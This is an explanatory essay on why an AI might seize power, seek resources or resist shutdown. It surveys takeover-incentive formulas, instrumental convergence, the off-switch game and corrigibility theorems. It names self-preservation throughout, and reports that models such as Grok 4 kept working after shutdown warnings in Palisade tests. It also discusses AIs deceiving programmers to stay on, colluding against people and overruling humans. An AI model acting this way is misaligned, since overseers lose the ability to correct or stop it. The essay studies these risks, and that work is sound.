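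How close an AI's values are to human values makes little difference to whether it would attempt an easy takeover. Suppose a world run by people would give the AI 99 per cent of everything it could want. If taking over had no downside and was certain to work, the AI would still gain the last 1 per cent by doing it. Even an AI with perfect human values might take over, perhaps gently, to make better use of the future than people would. The exception would be an AI that objected to takeover itself, for instance because it valued fairness and legitimacy.

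When takeover is difficult, the AI has more to weigh. Carlsmith's account of its incentives can be put in a simple formula. Let B be the value, to the AI, of its best peaceful option, c the cost it attaches to what it would have to do along the way (such as lying or killing), and p its chance of success. If it values success at 1 and failure at 0, an attempt is worthwhile when

p > B + c

With invented numbers, this gives:

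| The AI's values | B | c | Attempts takeover if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to human | 0.99 | 0 | 99% |
| Alien | 0.05 | 0 | 5% |
| Alien, with a strong aversion to lying and violence | 0.05 | 0.6 | 65% |

Fragility matters here because it lowers B. A paperclip maximiser wants a universe full of happy people no more than people want one full of paperclips, so each side has almost everything to lose. Fear of failure, by contrast, raises the AI's threshold. If the alien AI in the middle row thought a failed attempt as bad as success was good, its threshold would rise from 5 per cent to 52.5 per cent.

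B might also be higher than the fragility thesis suggests. Carlsmith mentions that people might not optimise their world to the extreme, that an AI may care a good deal about short-term matters, and that people could credibly promise to share power. An AI that needed help from other AIs would also have to share the gains with them, which makes success less attractive.

### Safe without being human-like

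In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith defends a position close to the bottom row of the table. He grants Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an AI optimising extremely hard for long-term goals that weren't exactly right would leave a world of roughly no value. But he doesn't think developers need to build an AI whose goals would be safe to optimise that hard. Yudkowsky calls such an AI a "sovereign", meaning one that people could safely let run all the galaxies with no way to stop it. Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions and reject any option that involves seizing control. People in the field often call these AIs "corrigible", although the word can also mean, more narrowly, that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off.

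His case rests on the difference between caring about outcomes and caring about actions. An AI whose goal was to minimise the number of lies in the world might lie today to prevent five lies tomorrow. An AI with a rule against lying would refuse to tell today's lie, even if refusing led it to tell five lies later. The rule only filters actions, so it gives the AI no outcome to maximise across the universe.

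Carlsmith argues that a filter can tolerate errors that would be disastrous in a sovereign. An AI might be safe partly because it cares about honesty. If honesty were replaced with "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matched it throughout training and testing, the AI would act strangely in some situations. But those situations might not include chances to take over, and even if they did, its strange behaviour might not be a takeover. Two honest people may also disagree about bizarre cases, yet we can still trust both of them in most new situations. Similarly, image classifiers misclassify doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person, but they handle new photographs quite well.

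Carlsmith concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares show, at most, that an AI's motives will generalise imperfectly. To predict catastrophe, they would also need to show that an AI with slightly different decision rules, which behaved identically in training, would probably go on to seek power in catastrophic ways. Carlsmith calls this the fragility of corrigibility, and he hasn't seen an argument for it.

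### Searching for gaps in the rule

Carlsmith accepts that people will want some AIs to achieve difficult long-term results, and the best reply starts there. Such an AI searches for plans that work, while its rules forbid some of the plans that would work best. Any dangerous plan that the rules wrongly permit is therefore likely to look attractive to it. Suppose the rules miss one dangerous plan in a million. An AI that considers 100 dangerous plans has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one the rules miss. If it considers 10 million, it will find about ten on average and, if the errors are independent, is almost certain to find at least one. The search therefore leads the AI to cases where schmonesty and honesty differ, even though nobody asked it to maximise schmonesty.

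Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem, and Carlsmith considers it one of the two biggest obstacles to his approach. He concedes in a note that small errors in a rule are a serious problem when the rule has to restrain a separate drive to maximise something. The other obstacle is deciding how much weight the AI should give the rule. With too little weight, the AI will break the rule when enough is at stake, and with too much, it may be so cautious about breaking it that it is useless.

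Two more essays from the book's online material add to this reply. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"* argues that special exceptions, in which an AI suspends its normal problem-solving while programmers correct it, are much more fragile than a unified set of dispositions. It adds that researchers have struggled to define corrigibility even in toy models. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* points out that a superintelligence would have options no person or AI has ever had, so nearly all its choices would be extreme, and a rule that failed only in extreme cases would fail often.

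Carlsmith answers that developers could raise an AI's abilities only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it more freedom. He mainly wants to trust AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict, and have them help make the next generation safe. This would keep each step small. But developers in a race may not be so patient, and an AI that was already scheming could behave well in the tests. Carlsmith also worries about scheming, and thinks strange motives could lead to it.

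MIRI researcher Max Harms proposes removing the conflict between goal and rule by making corrigibility the AI's only goal. According to Robert Wiblin's October 2025 interview with him, essentially nobody had tested the idea, and there were no benchmarks or training runs.

The search problem is a good reason to expect that imperfect rules become less safe as an AI gets better at planning. It doesn't show how quickly that happens, so it doesn't justify the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares express. But their practical conclusion may not require near-certainty. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reposts some of their arguments, says that someone much less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares can still conclude that building superintelligence now is reckless. Carlsmith himself calls relying on powerful AIs with alien motives extremely scary, and says we should try very hard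 to avoid it.

### Governing everything and sharing power

An AI that governed everything would need every value that a good future depends on, and its understanding of each would have to hold up in situations nobody had imagined. Developers wouldn't necessarily have to list these values. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could in principle aim for whatever people are trying to achieve, or would be trying to achieve if they were wiser, but they don't think current methods could reliably instil that goal. Many humans might not have good enough values to govern everything either, and Carlsmith is reluctant to install even a perfectly benevolent AI dictator.

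To share power peacefully, an AI only has to prefer its peaceful options to attempting a takeover, and an AI with fairly alien values can have that preference. In another interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill suggests making AIs averse to risk. Suppose an AI can either accept a guaranteed 1 per cent of the world's resources or gamble on getting everything or nothing. If it values resources in direct proportion to their amount, it will gamble whenever its chance of winning is above 1 per cent. If it values them by their square root, the offer is worth a tenth as much to it as having everything, so it will gamble only if its chance is above 10 per cent. Offering it a quarter of all resources would raise that threshold to 50 per cent.

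Some odd preferences may take even fewer resources to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* expresses the hope that an AI whose main fault was such a preference would concentrate on helping its developers once they had satisfied that preference. But if the AI also had ambitious goals, satisfying the preference might leave it freer to pursue those instead.

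Bargains like these work only while takeover is risky for the AI. An AI that wanted everything and was certain to win would not settle for less. If people ever build an AI that strong, its values will have to be good enough for it to govern, or it will have to refuse to seize control, whatever plan it thinks of.

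## Why would an AI with different goals want resources and power?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that resources and control are useful for achieving most goals, even though few goals are about power. If it holds, an AI that only wanted to play chess or calculate the digits of pi would still want resources and control. This matters because people only need to bargain with an AI that wants something they have.

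### Means that suit almost any goal

Steve Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, describes a hypothetical robot whose only goal is to play chess. It couldn't play chess if it were unplugged, so it would resist anyone who tried to unplug it. It would also try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. Omohundro compares it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Barriers might not stop it, since it would treat them as problems to solve. A later piece on his website, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), adds that the robot could use money for chess books and tutors, and that it would want to spread its copies widely so that losing one mattered less.

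Bostrom generalized this idea in 2012. He argued that some means would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five such means and acknowledges exceptions to them.

| Means | Why it helps | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | The AI can keep working towards its goal | An exact copy could do the work instead |
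| Keeping its present goals | A future self with other goals would work for something else | Others will only deal with it if it changes its goals |
| Becoming more intelligent | It makes better decisions | It already has reliable expert advice |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same inputs | Development costs more than the technology is worth |
| More resources | Physical projects need matter, energy and time | Rivals of similar strength already hold them |

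Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word wrongly suggests an inner urge. People file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, not because they have a drive to file them.

Some philosophers question the reasoning behind the list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that the argument for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts can support it.

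Researchers also disagree about how consistently an AI would pursue its goals. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to become more consistent over time. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, and a rival could profit from these circular preferences. A system that could inspect itself would want to remove such faults. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies has little reason to fix them. Grace adds that attempts to fix them may fail. An AI that notices a contradiction in how it ranks oranges and pears might decide to value them equally and still have circular preferences among fruit.

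### Why a modest goal might not stay modest

Even an AI with a small, finite goal can have a reason to keep gathering resources. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so checking again slightly improves its expected success. Suppose the chance of an undetected mistake is one in a million, and each check cuts it by a factor of ten. The benefit of another check shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so an AI with no other goals would keep checking and keep gathering resources to check with.

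The example assumes that checking has no downside for the AI. If the AI disliked each check as much as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, it would check three times and stop. So even a slight dislike of effort or disruption might be enough to make an AI with a limited goal stop, though the limited goal alone isn't.

An AI whose goal concerns only a small place can also have reason to expand. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. It could use the resources of other star systems to defend the planet and to calculate how best to use it. With mature technology, it might only have to build one self-reproducing spacecraft, whose descendants would carry out the rest of the expansion. An AI that gives less weight to events further in the future might still expand, because it would give less weight to the resources that later expansion would take as well as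 to the benefits.

Some goals give an AI little reason to seek resources or power. Grace notes that someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to improve their chess. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow describes an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so developing advanced technology first would just delay it. Time pressure like this protects people only if the AI can't gain anything useful in the time it has, and a very fast AI might steal computing power within seconds.

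An AI whose goal is about how to act, such as the kind of rule against lying that Carlsmith describes, can follow it without owning anything. The less single-minded systems that Grace thinks companies might prefer would also have little use for power. For example, she describes a house-tidying robot that runs on a huge set of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would not tend to look for strange new ways to keep the house tidy, such as removing the people who make the mess.

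### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced these examples with mathematics. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward. A reward function is the list of these rewards, and it represents the agent's goal. In their main example, the agent begins by making an irreversible choice between:

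- a larger room with two places, where it can stay in either place or move between them;
- a smaller room with two places, where it can stay in only one and must leave the other as soon as it arrives;
- shutdown, a single state that it can never leave.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

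V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent could earn from state s onwards. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards, and E is the average over possible reward functions.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward (γ close to 1). Shutdown gives it one random number, which is 1/2 on average. The larger room gives it the higher of two, which is 2/3 on average.

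| Choice | Power | Share of goals for which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Larger room | 0.67 | 47% |
| Smaller room | 0.58 | 29% |
| Shutdown | 0.50 | 24% |

The theorem doesn't assume random rewards. We can start from any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. The example has eight states, including the starting point and the entrance to each room, so eight different rewards can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 ways. We count the arrangements for which entering the larger room is optimal and entering the smaller one isn't, and those for which the reverse is true. The first count is at least as high as the second, whatever reward function we start with. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions favour the larger room.

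The proof relies on exchanging the two rooms' rewards, which turns any arrangement that favours the smaller room into one that favours the larger room. Each arrangement favouring the smaller room therefore has its own counterpart favouring the larger one, so at least as many arrangements favour the larger room.

"Most" in this sense is weaker than it sounds. Every arrangement counts equally, however unlikely training is to produce it. Ties are also allowed. When a single state carries all the reward and only the long run matters, two of the eight arrangements favour the larger room, two favour the smaller room, one favours shutdown and three make no difference. Finally, only two options are compared at a time. In the table, the larger room beats each alternative, even though 53 per cent of goals favour something else.

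A related result compares shutdown with everything else the agent could do in the long run. One of the alternatives is best in at least as many arrangements as shutdown is, and in 76 per cent of those in the table. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies reaches one final state, while a player who survives can reach thousands. Turner and colleagues infer that agents pursuing their long-run average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

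They also show that the most powerful position isn't always the best one to aim for. In another small example, one move gives the agent more power than the alternative (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of random goals, because it is a detour for the rest. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorem covers agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe, which no real AI does. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned, real-world policies.

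### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that discussions of instrumental convergence run together three claims that need separate support:

1. *Goal realisation:* some things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. *Goal pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. *Catastrophic goal pursuit:* they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

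Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Very few people seek total control over humanity, partly because they would fail and partly because most people don't want it. Even if resources and power would be useful to an AI, we need to know what else it would value, and how much, before concluding that it would cause a catastrophe to get them.

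The theorem does little to fill this gap. An agent with more power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is better placed to achieve its goals, even if those goals are to save the whales or help humanity. Its goals might not require it to take anything from people. Thorstad also argues that the result about shutdown belongs to a later step. It might explain why people couldn't switch off an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the AI would try to.

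He then uses the theorem's reasoning to reach an absurd result. In his example, designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that the agent can move around freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the theorem, "most" reward functions favour Dreamland over each room. The designers could fill it with harmless internal activities such as counting sheep.

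If the theorem is a good guide to real AIs, they would tend to go to Dreamland and stay there, so we would have an easy way to make them safe. A defender could reply that an intelligent agent would recognise Dreamland's states as much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but accepting it means giving up the idea that we can predict behaviour by counting states. Shutdown might then be no less attractive than Dreamland, even though shutdown is only one state.

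His other objection is that the rearranged goals matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Suppose an agent gives shutdown a reward of 3, each place in the smaller room 2, each place in the larger room 1, and everything else 0. It will choose shutdown because it acts on the values it has, even though many rearrangements of these rewards would make it go elsewhere.

Thorstad uses himself as a comparison. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have had those values. If blackmail and murder are added as options, there are many more ways to assign the numbers so that he would do something terrible, but he is no more likely to do it. He thinks the same could be true of an AI that is reasonably good at learning values and reasonably well trained.

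Dreamland is a convincing objection to counting states, but it doesn't make an AI with goals about the outside world safe. An AI that wanted to build paperclip factories couldn't build them from inside Dreamland, so it would stay out, however many states Dreamland had. The danger comes from what such an AI wants, so we have to ask which goals AIs would have.

### Goals chosen at random

Gallow, much as Thorstad does, distinguishes between whether something would be useful and whether it is rational to pursue it. For example, being a billionaire might help him, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much time and probably fail. He then grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence called Sia has random desires. Each possible outcome gets a value independent of the others, and Sia chooses whatever has the highest expected value for her.

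In a one-off choice between any two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, however complicated the actions are and even if one would give her far more resources. But Gallow finds some biases in other decisions.

Sia tends to leave less to chance. Actions with more predictable outcomes have more extreme expected values, so they are more often the best of three or more options. In one example with three options, the most predictable has a 38 per cent chance of being the best, the next 33 per cent and the least predictable 29 per cent. It isn't clear that exterminating humanity would be the predictable option, since the result might depend on how people fought back.

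An AI whose desires were set at random would tend to keep them. Suppose it will later choose between two prizes, but changing its desires would make it certain to choose the first. It could keep its desires and take the first prize, keep them and take the second, or change them and take the first. If its values for these three outcomes are set at random in the same way, each outcome is equally likely to be the one it values most. Two of the three involve keeping its desires, so it will keep them two times out of three.

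An agent tends to choose actions that leave it more choices later. Suppose it can take today's prize or wait for one of 99 others, each available on a different day. Today's prize has only a 1 per cent chance of being the best, so the agent will almost certainly wait.

An AI biased towards options that leave it more choices later may still risk its own death. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If her desires are random, she is more likely to prefer roulette, all else being equal, because it leads to more decisions. Killing everyone might also reduce her future choices, since other thinking agents tend to force decisions on her.

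Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. An option can also be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone choosing a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either.

### A defence that doesn't need random goals

The strongest defence of instrumental convergence starts from a weakness in Gallow's test, which values every outcome independently, so that an AI that likes a world with a thousand paperclips is no more likely to like one with two thousand. But wanting more of the same thing is what makes resources useful. An AI that wants more paperclips, proofs or certainty can use extra energy to get them, whereas an AI with random desires might strongly prefer not to have the extra energy.

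Training is likely to produce goals of this kind, because companies want AIs that get results. A system that runs a business or searches for a cure has to obtain money, computing power and cooperation, and training will reward it for doing so effectively. If it comes to care about results in the world and not just its current task, it will have a use for more of these things. Grace replies that people rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AIs with very long-term goals. That would make plans to colonise the galaxy less likely. But a goal lasting a few years might still justify a takeover that took only months.

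An AI could also have many goals, and one goal that always benefits from more resources might be enough to give it a use for everything left over. If an AI had ten goals, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of being like that, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the same calculation can support optimism. If each goal had the same independent chance of including a strong objection to disempowering people, the chance of at least one such objection would also be about 89 per cent.

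This defence makes a good case that many capable AIs would want more resources. The remaining disagreement is about how strong their other values would be. Thorstad expects training to give an AI enough concern for people to rule out catastrophic methods, while Cotra fears that training will only teach it to appear concerned. Greater intelligence doesn't settle whether an AI would use such methods. Better technology can make resources easier to obtain, but as Gallow points out, what an agent counts against a plan depends on what it wants. An AI that cares about people will count their deaths against a plan, however easily it could cause them.

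### Trade, law and takeover

Even an AI that wants more resources and cares nothing for people might prefer to trade. In an example from Grace, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could agree to make red cubes, but if there wasn't enough energy for both projects, they might fight over it or agree to divide it.

The case for compromise is strongest in a world of many AIs with different goals and comparable strength. An AI that broke the law would risk retaliation from the other AIs as well as from people. If it was better than people at useful work, it could become rich by selling that work, without fighting a war. It would also benefit from secure property rights, because newer AIs might one day be able to rob it. Similarly, most societies don't confiscate the savings of people over 80, even though younger people could overpower them, partly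 because younger people expect to be old themselves.

A simple bargaining model shows how strength affects such a deal. Let p be the AI's chance of winning a fight and d the share of the world's resources that the fight would destroy. Assume that the AI values resources in proportion to their amount and gets nothing if it loses. Fighting is then worth p(1 − d) to the AI, so the most that people can keep without making a fight attractive is

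1 − p(1 − d)

| AI's chance of winning | Resources destroyed by fighting | Most that people can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 99% | 20% | 21% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

As long as fighting would destroy something, some deal is better for both sides than a fight. But as the AI gets stronger and fighting destroys less, the largest share that people can demand falls towards nothing. An AI that had accepted 40 per cent of the resources when the sides were equal would want to renegotiate once it was almost certain to win. Bostrom warns that an AI may cooperate while this serves its goals and turn on people as soon as its situation changes. He also says that other powerful agents complicate an AI's reasons to expand in ways we don't fully understand.

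Having many AIs doesn't guarantee that people will fare well, because the AIs could cooperate to take what people own and divide it among themselves. Each AI would then have to trust the others not to turn on it next. People find it hard to make promises that still bind them when their interests change, but Bostrom suggests that AIs might manage it by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal and letting others verify the change. If other AIs could check an AI's goals but people couldn't, the AIs might be able to make binding agreements that left people out.

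On the other hand, AIs with very different goals might find it hard to form a coalition, and they might fear setting a precedent for robbing the weak. Their interest in the law would also depend on whether it protected them. Grace thinks it plausible that AIs will receive no wages and that people will own them. This would slow their accumulation of power, but an AI that can't own anything has less to lose if the legal order collapses.

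### When a wrong goal leads to a bid for control

An AI with unintended goals would have good reason to seize control if all of the following were true:

1. It makes long plans and follows them consistently, including in unfamiliar situations.
2. It has goals about the outside world that last long enough for a takeover to pay off, and that more resources or greater security would help it achieve.
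3. It doesn't care enough about people, or about how it achieves its goals, to reject a takeover.
4. It expects a takeover to succeed at an acceptable cost, alone or with allies, and no peaceful arrangement offers it as much.

Developers can try to prevent any of these conditions by building systems for narrow tasks, giving them short-term goals, training them to reject certain methods, or limiting what any one system can do. They would have to succeed with every system strong enough to take over, because a system that met the conditions would still be unsafe even if many others did not.

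No present AI could reasonably expect to defeat everyone else, so the fourth condition isn't met. METR hasn't seen agents make egregious bids for long-term power outside artificial scenarios, but this is only weak evidence about the second and third conditions, because an AI that wanted control and understood its situation would have good reason to wait.

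## Would it resist being shut down?

Omohundro's chess robot would resist being unplugged because it couldn't play chess afterwards, and most tasks give an AI the same reason to stay on. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". But other reasons can outweigh this one. An AI might care more about doing what people ask, or it might take their wish to switch it off as a sign that it is making a mistake.

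### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is a simple model of the second possibility. A robot wants whatever is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. When considering an action, it can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

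Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the human always judges correctly, they will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot does better by leaving its off switch alone because the human knows something it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad.

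People make mistakes, though. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

Waiting is worth more than 7 only while e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. If the human is wrong a quarter of the time, waiting is worth 6.25, and a robot that acts only in the human's interest will bypass the switch. Sometimes it should, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

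The threshold also falls as the robot grows more confident. If it puts the chance that the action is good at 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so an error rate of 2 per cent makes it act alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

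*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses one of Russell's examples to show how little human error is enough to give an AI reason to act without asking. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking Alice an expensive hotel. It believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer has more than about a 1.2 per cent chance of being misleading, Rob does better by booking without asking.

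An AI can overrule people even if it values information about what they want. Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice. But suppose her answers are misleading 2 per cent of the time and she says no. The chance that she would like the hotel falls to about 16 per cent. Rob would book it anyway, because she would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose only 5 on average if she didn't.

Neth also doubts that every AI would value the information. The standard proof that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic AI should allow for its own mistakes. These objections show that deference isn't guaranteed, but they don't show how often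 an AI would refuse to defer. Neth replies that one refusal could be enough if the action was irreversible, and that misleading signals are too common among people to assume refusals would be rare.

The game also assumes that the robot already wants what is best for people, which training on a proxy may fail to produce. An AI could be uncertain about the details of a wrong goal and still resist being stopped. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagine an AI that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It would be eager to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

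### Building an AI that accepts correction

Soares and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

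They study a small part of this problem, an AI with a shutdown button. The obvious design rewards the AI for doing its task until somebody presses the button, and for shutting down after that. The second reward is hard to choose. Suppose the AI expects a reward of 10 from its task, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its programmers will press the button. It could deceive them, which would take 1 unit of work and cut the chance to 10 per cent.

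| Reward for shutting down | Value of honesty | Value of deception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 |

If the AI gets a reward of 0 for being shut down, it deceives its programmers to stay on. If the reward is 20, it is honest, but it wants them to press the shutdown button and might deliberately do something harmful to get them to press it. Only a reward equal to what the AI expects from its task removes both incentives. Stuart Armstrong proposed a correcting term that keeps adjusting the reward so that the two always match. But an AI that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button also has no reason to keep the button working, and Soares and colleagues found other problems with such agents.

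Soares and colleagues also reject simply adding penalties for deception, because the AI would search for gaps in them. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They want a design that never gives the AI an incentive to deceive, but none of the designs they examined met all their requirements.

### Thornley's theorems and a proposed way out

Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that the difficulty isn't limited to one way of setting rewards. Under conditions that mostly look harmless, an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to stop it from being pressed, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed.

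A useful agent will rarely be indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. Thornley imagines an AI that discovers facts and prefers to discover more of them. It might have a short life or a long one, and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either. That gives 36 ways of pairing a short life with a long one. If the agent can rank every pair of options consistently, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs, because adding a single fact to one side makes it prefer that side. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the button. Thornley's third theorem is that more patient agents will sacrifice more now to influence the button later, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

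The tie breaks so easily because the theorem assumes that the agent can rank everything, which people often can't do. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to mint without. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training AIs to have gaps like this in their preferences. The agent would have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they were.

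Suppose an AI that wants paperclips is equally likely to run for one day, making 10 clips, or for ten days, making 100. By giving up one clip, it could guarantee that it runs for all ten days. An ordinary maximiser compares an average of 55 clips with a certain 99, so it blocks the early shutdown. Thornley's agent considers each length separately. Giving up a clip would leave it with 9 instead of 10 if it runs for one day, and 99 instead of 100 if it runs for ten. Both are worse, so it doesn't block the shutdown, even though it has the wrong goal.

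To train such an agent, developers would give it less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, and prevent it from seeing or remembering its earlier choices. It would then learn to choose between lengths at random. Thornley and his colleagues found that this works in simple simulated agents. Thornley offers the method as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to give an AI the right goals and to make it averse to resisting shutdown.

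An online essay, *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, points out that an agent with preference gaps might still manipulate its shutdown button if doing so improved its prospects among outcomes it can compare. A commenter defending one such proposal replies that his agent would already prefer not resisting shutdown to resisting it in any way. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines preference gaps with the uncertainty of the off-switch game, in a model where the AI can block or cause its own shutdown.

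Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the remedy makes agents less useful. In one small simulated world, an agent can press a button that makes the game last longer, giving it time to collect more coins. An agent trained in Thornley's way presses the button only about half the time, however many coins it could collect in the longer game. This is the intended behaviour when people want to stop the AI, but a drawback when they want it to carry on.

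Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as the theorems suggest. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI might prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once people ask it to. The request gives it evidence that continuing would do harm, and if it cares about people's wishes, ignoring them is bad in itself. Thornley's first theorem, by contrast, assumes that the agent doesn't mind whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

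Thornley replies that we can't rely on training to make an AI care strongly enough about human wishes in a wide enough range of situations. Thorstad answers that an AI can be far from perfectly obedient and still care enough about people to heed an urgent warning of catastrophe. His dog isn't perfectly obedient either, he says, but "he will not eat me". So they disagree mainly about how reliably training instils respect for human wishes, which experiments can begin to test.

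### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, began publishing the best-known tests in 2025. Its researchers gave models a series of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still answered more problems after that.

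Thorstad reports a test of thirteen models in which the three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time when nobody had asked them to accept it. When the user's instructions included this request, resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and 0 in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67 per cent when the user added that it should allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task, and to 2 per cent when the user said that the request took priority over every other instruction.

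Stricter wording didn't always reduce resistance to shutdown. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent in one comparison. Palisade varied the placement of the instructions as well as their wording, so these figures may come from a different placement. The Palisade researchers considered survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as explanations, but thought these couldn't fully explain the resistance.

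A team at Google DeepMind suspected that ambiguous instructions explained most of the resistance. A model told to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop it from finishing has to guess which instruction matters more. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the test. The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter standard than Palisade's.

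| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| User says in advance that the model must comply | 84% |
| User says that shutdown takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| Same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

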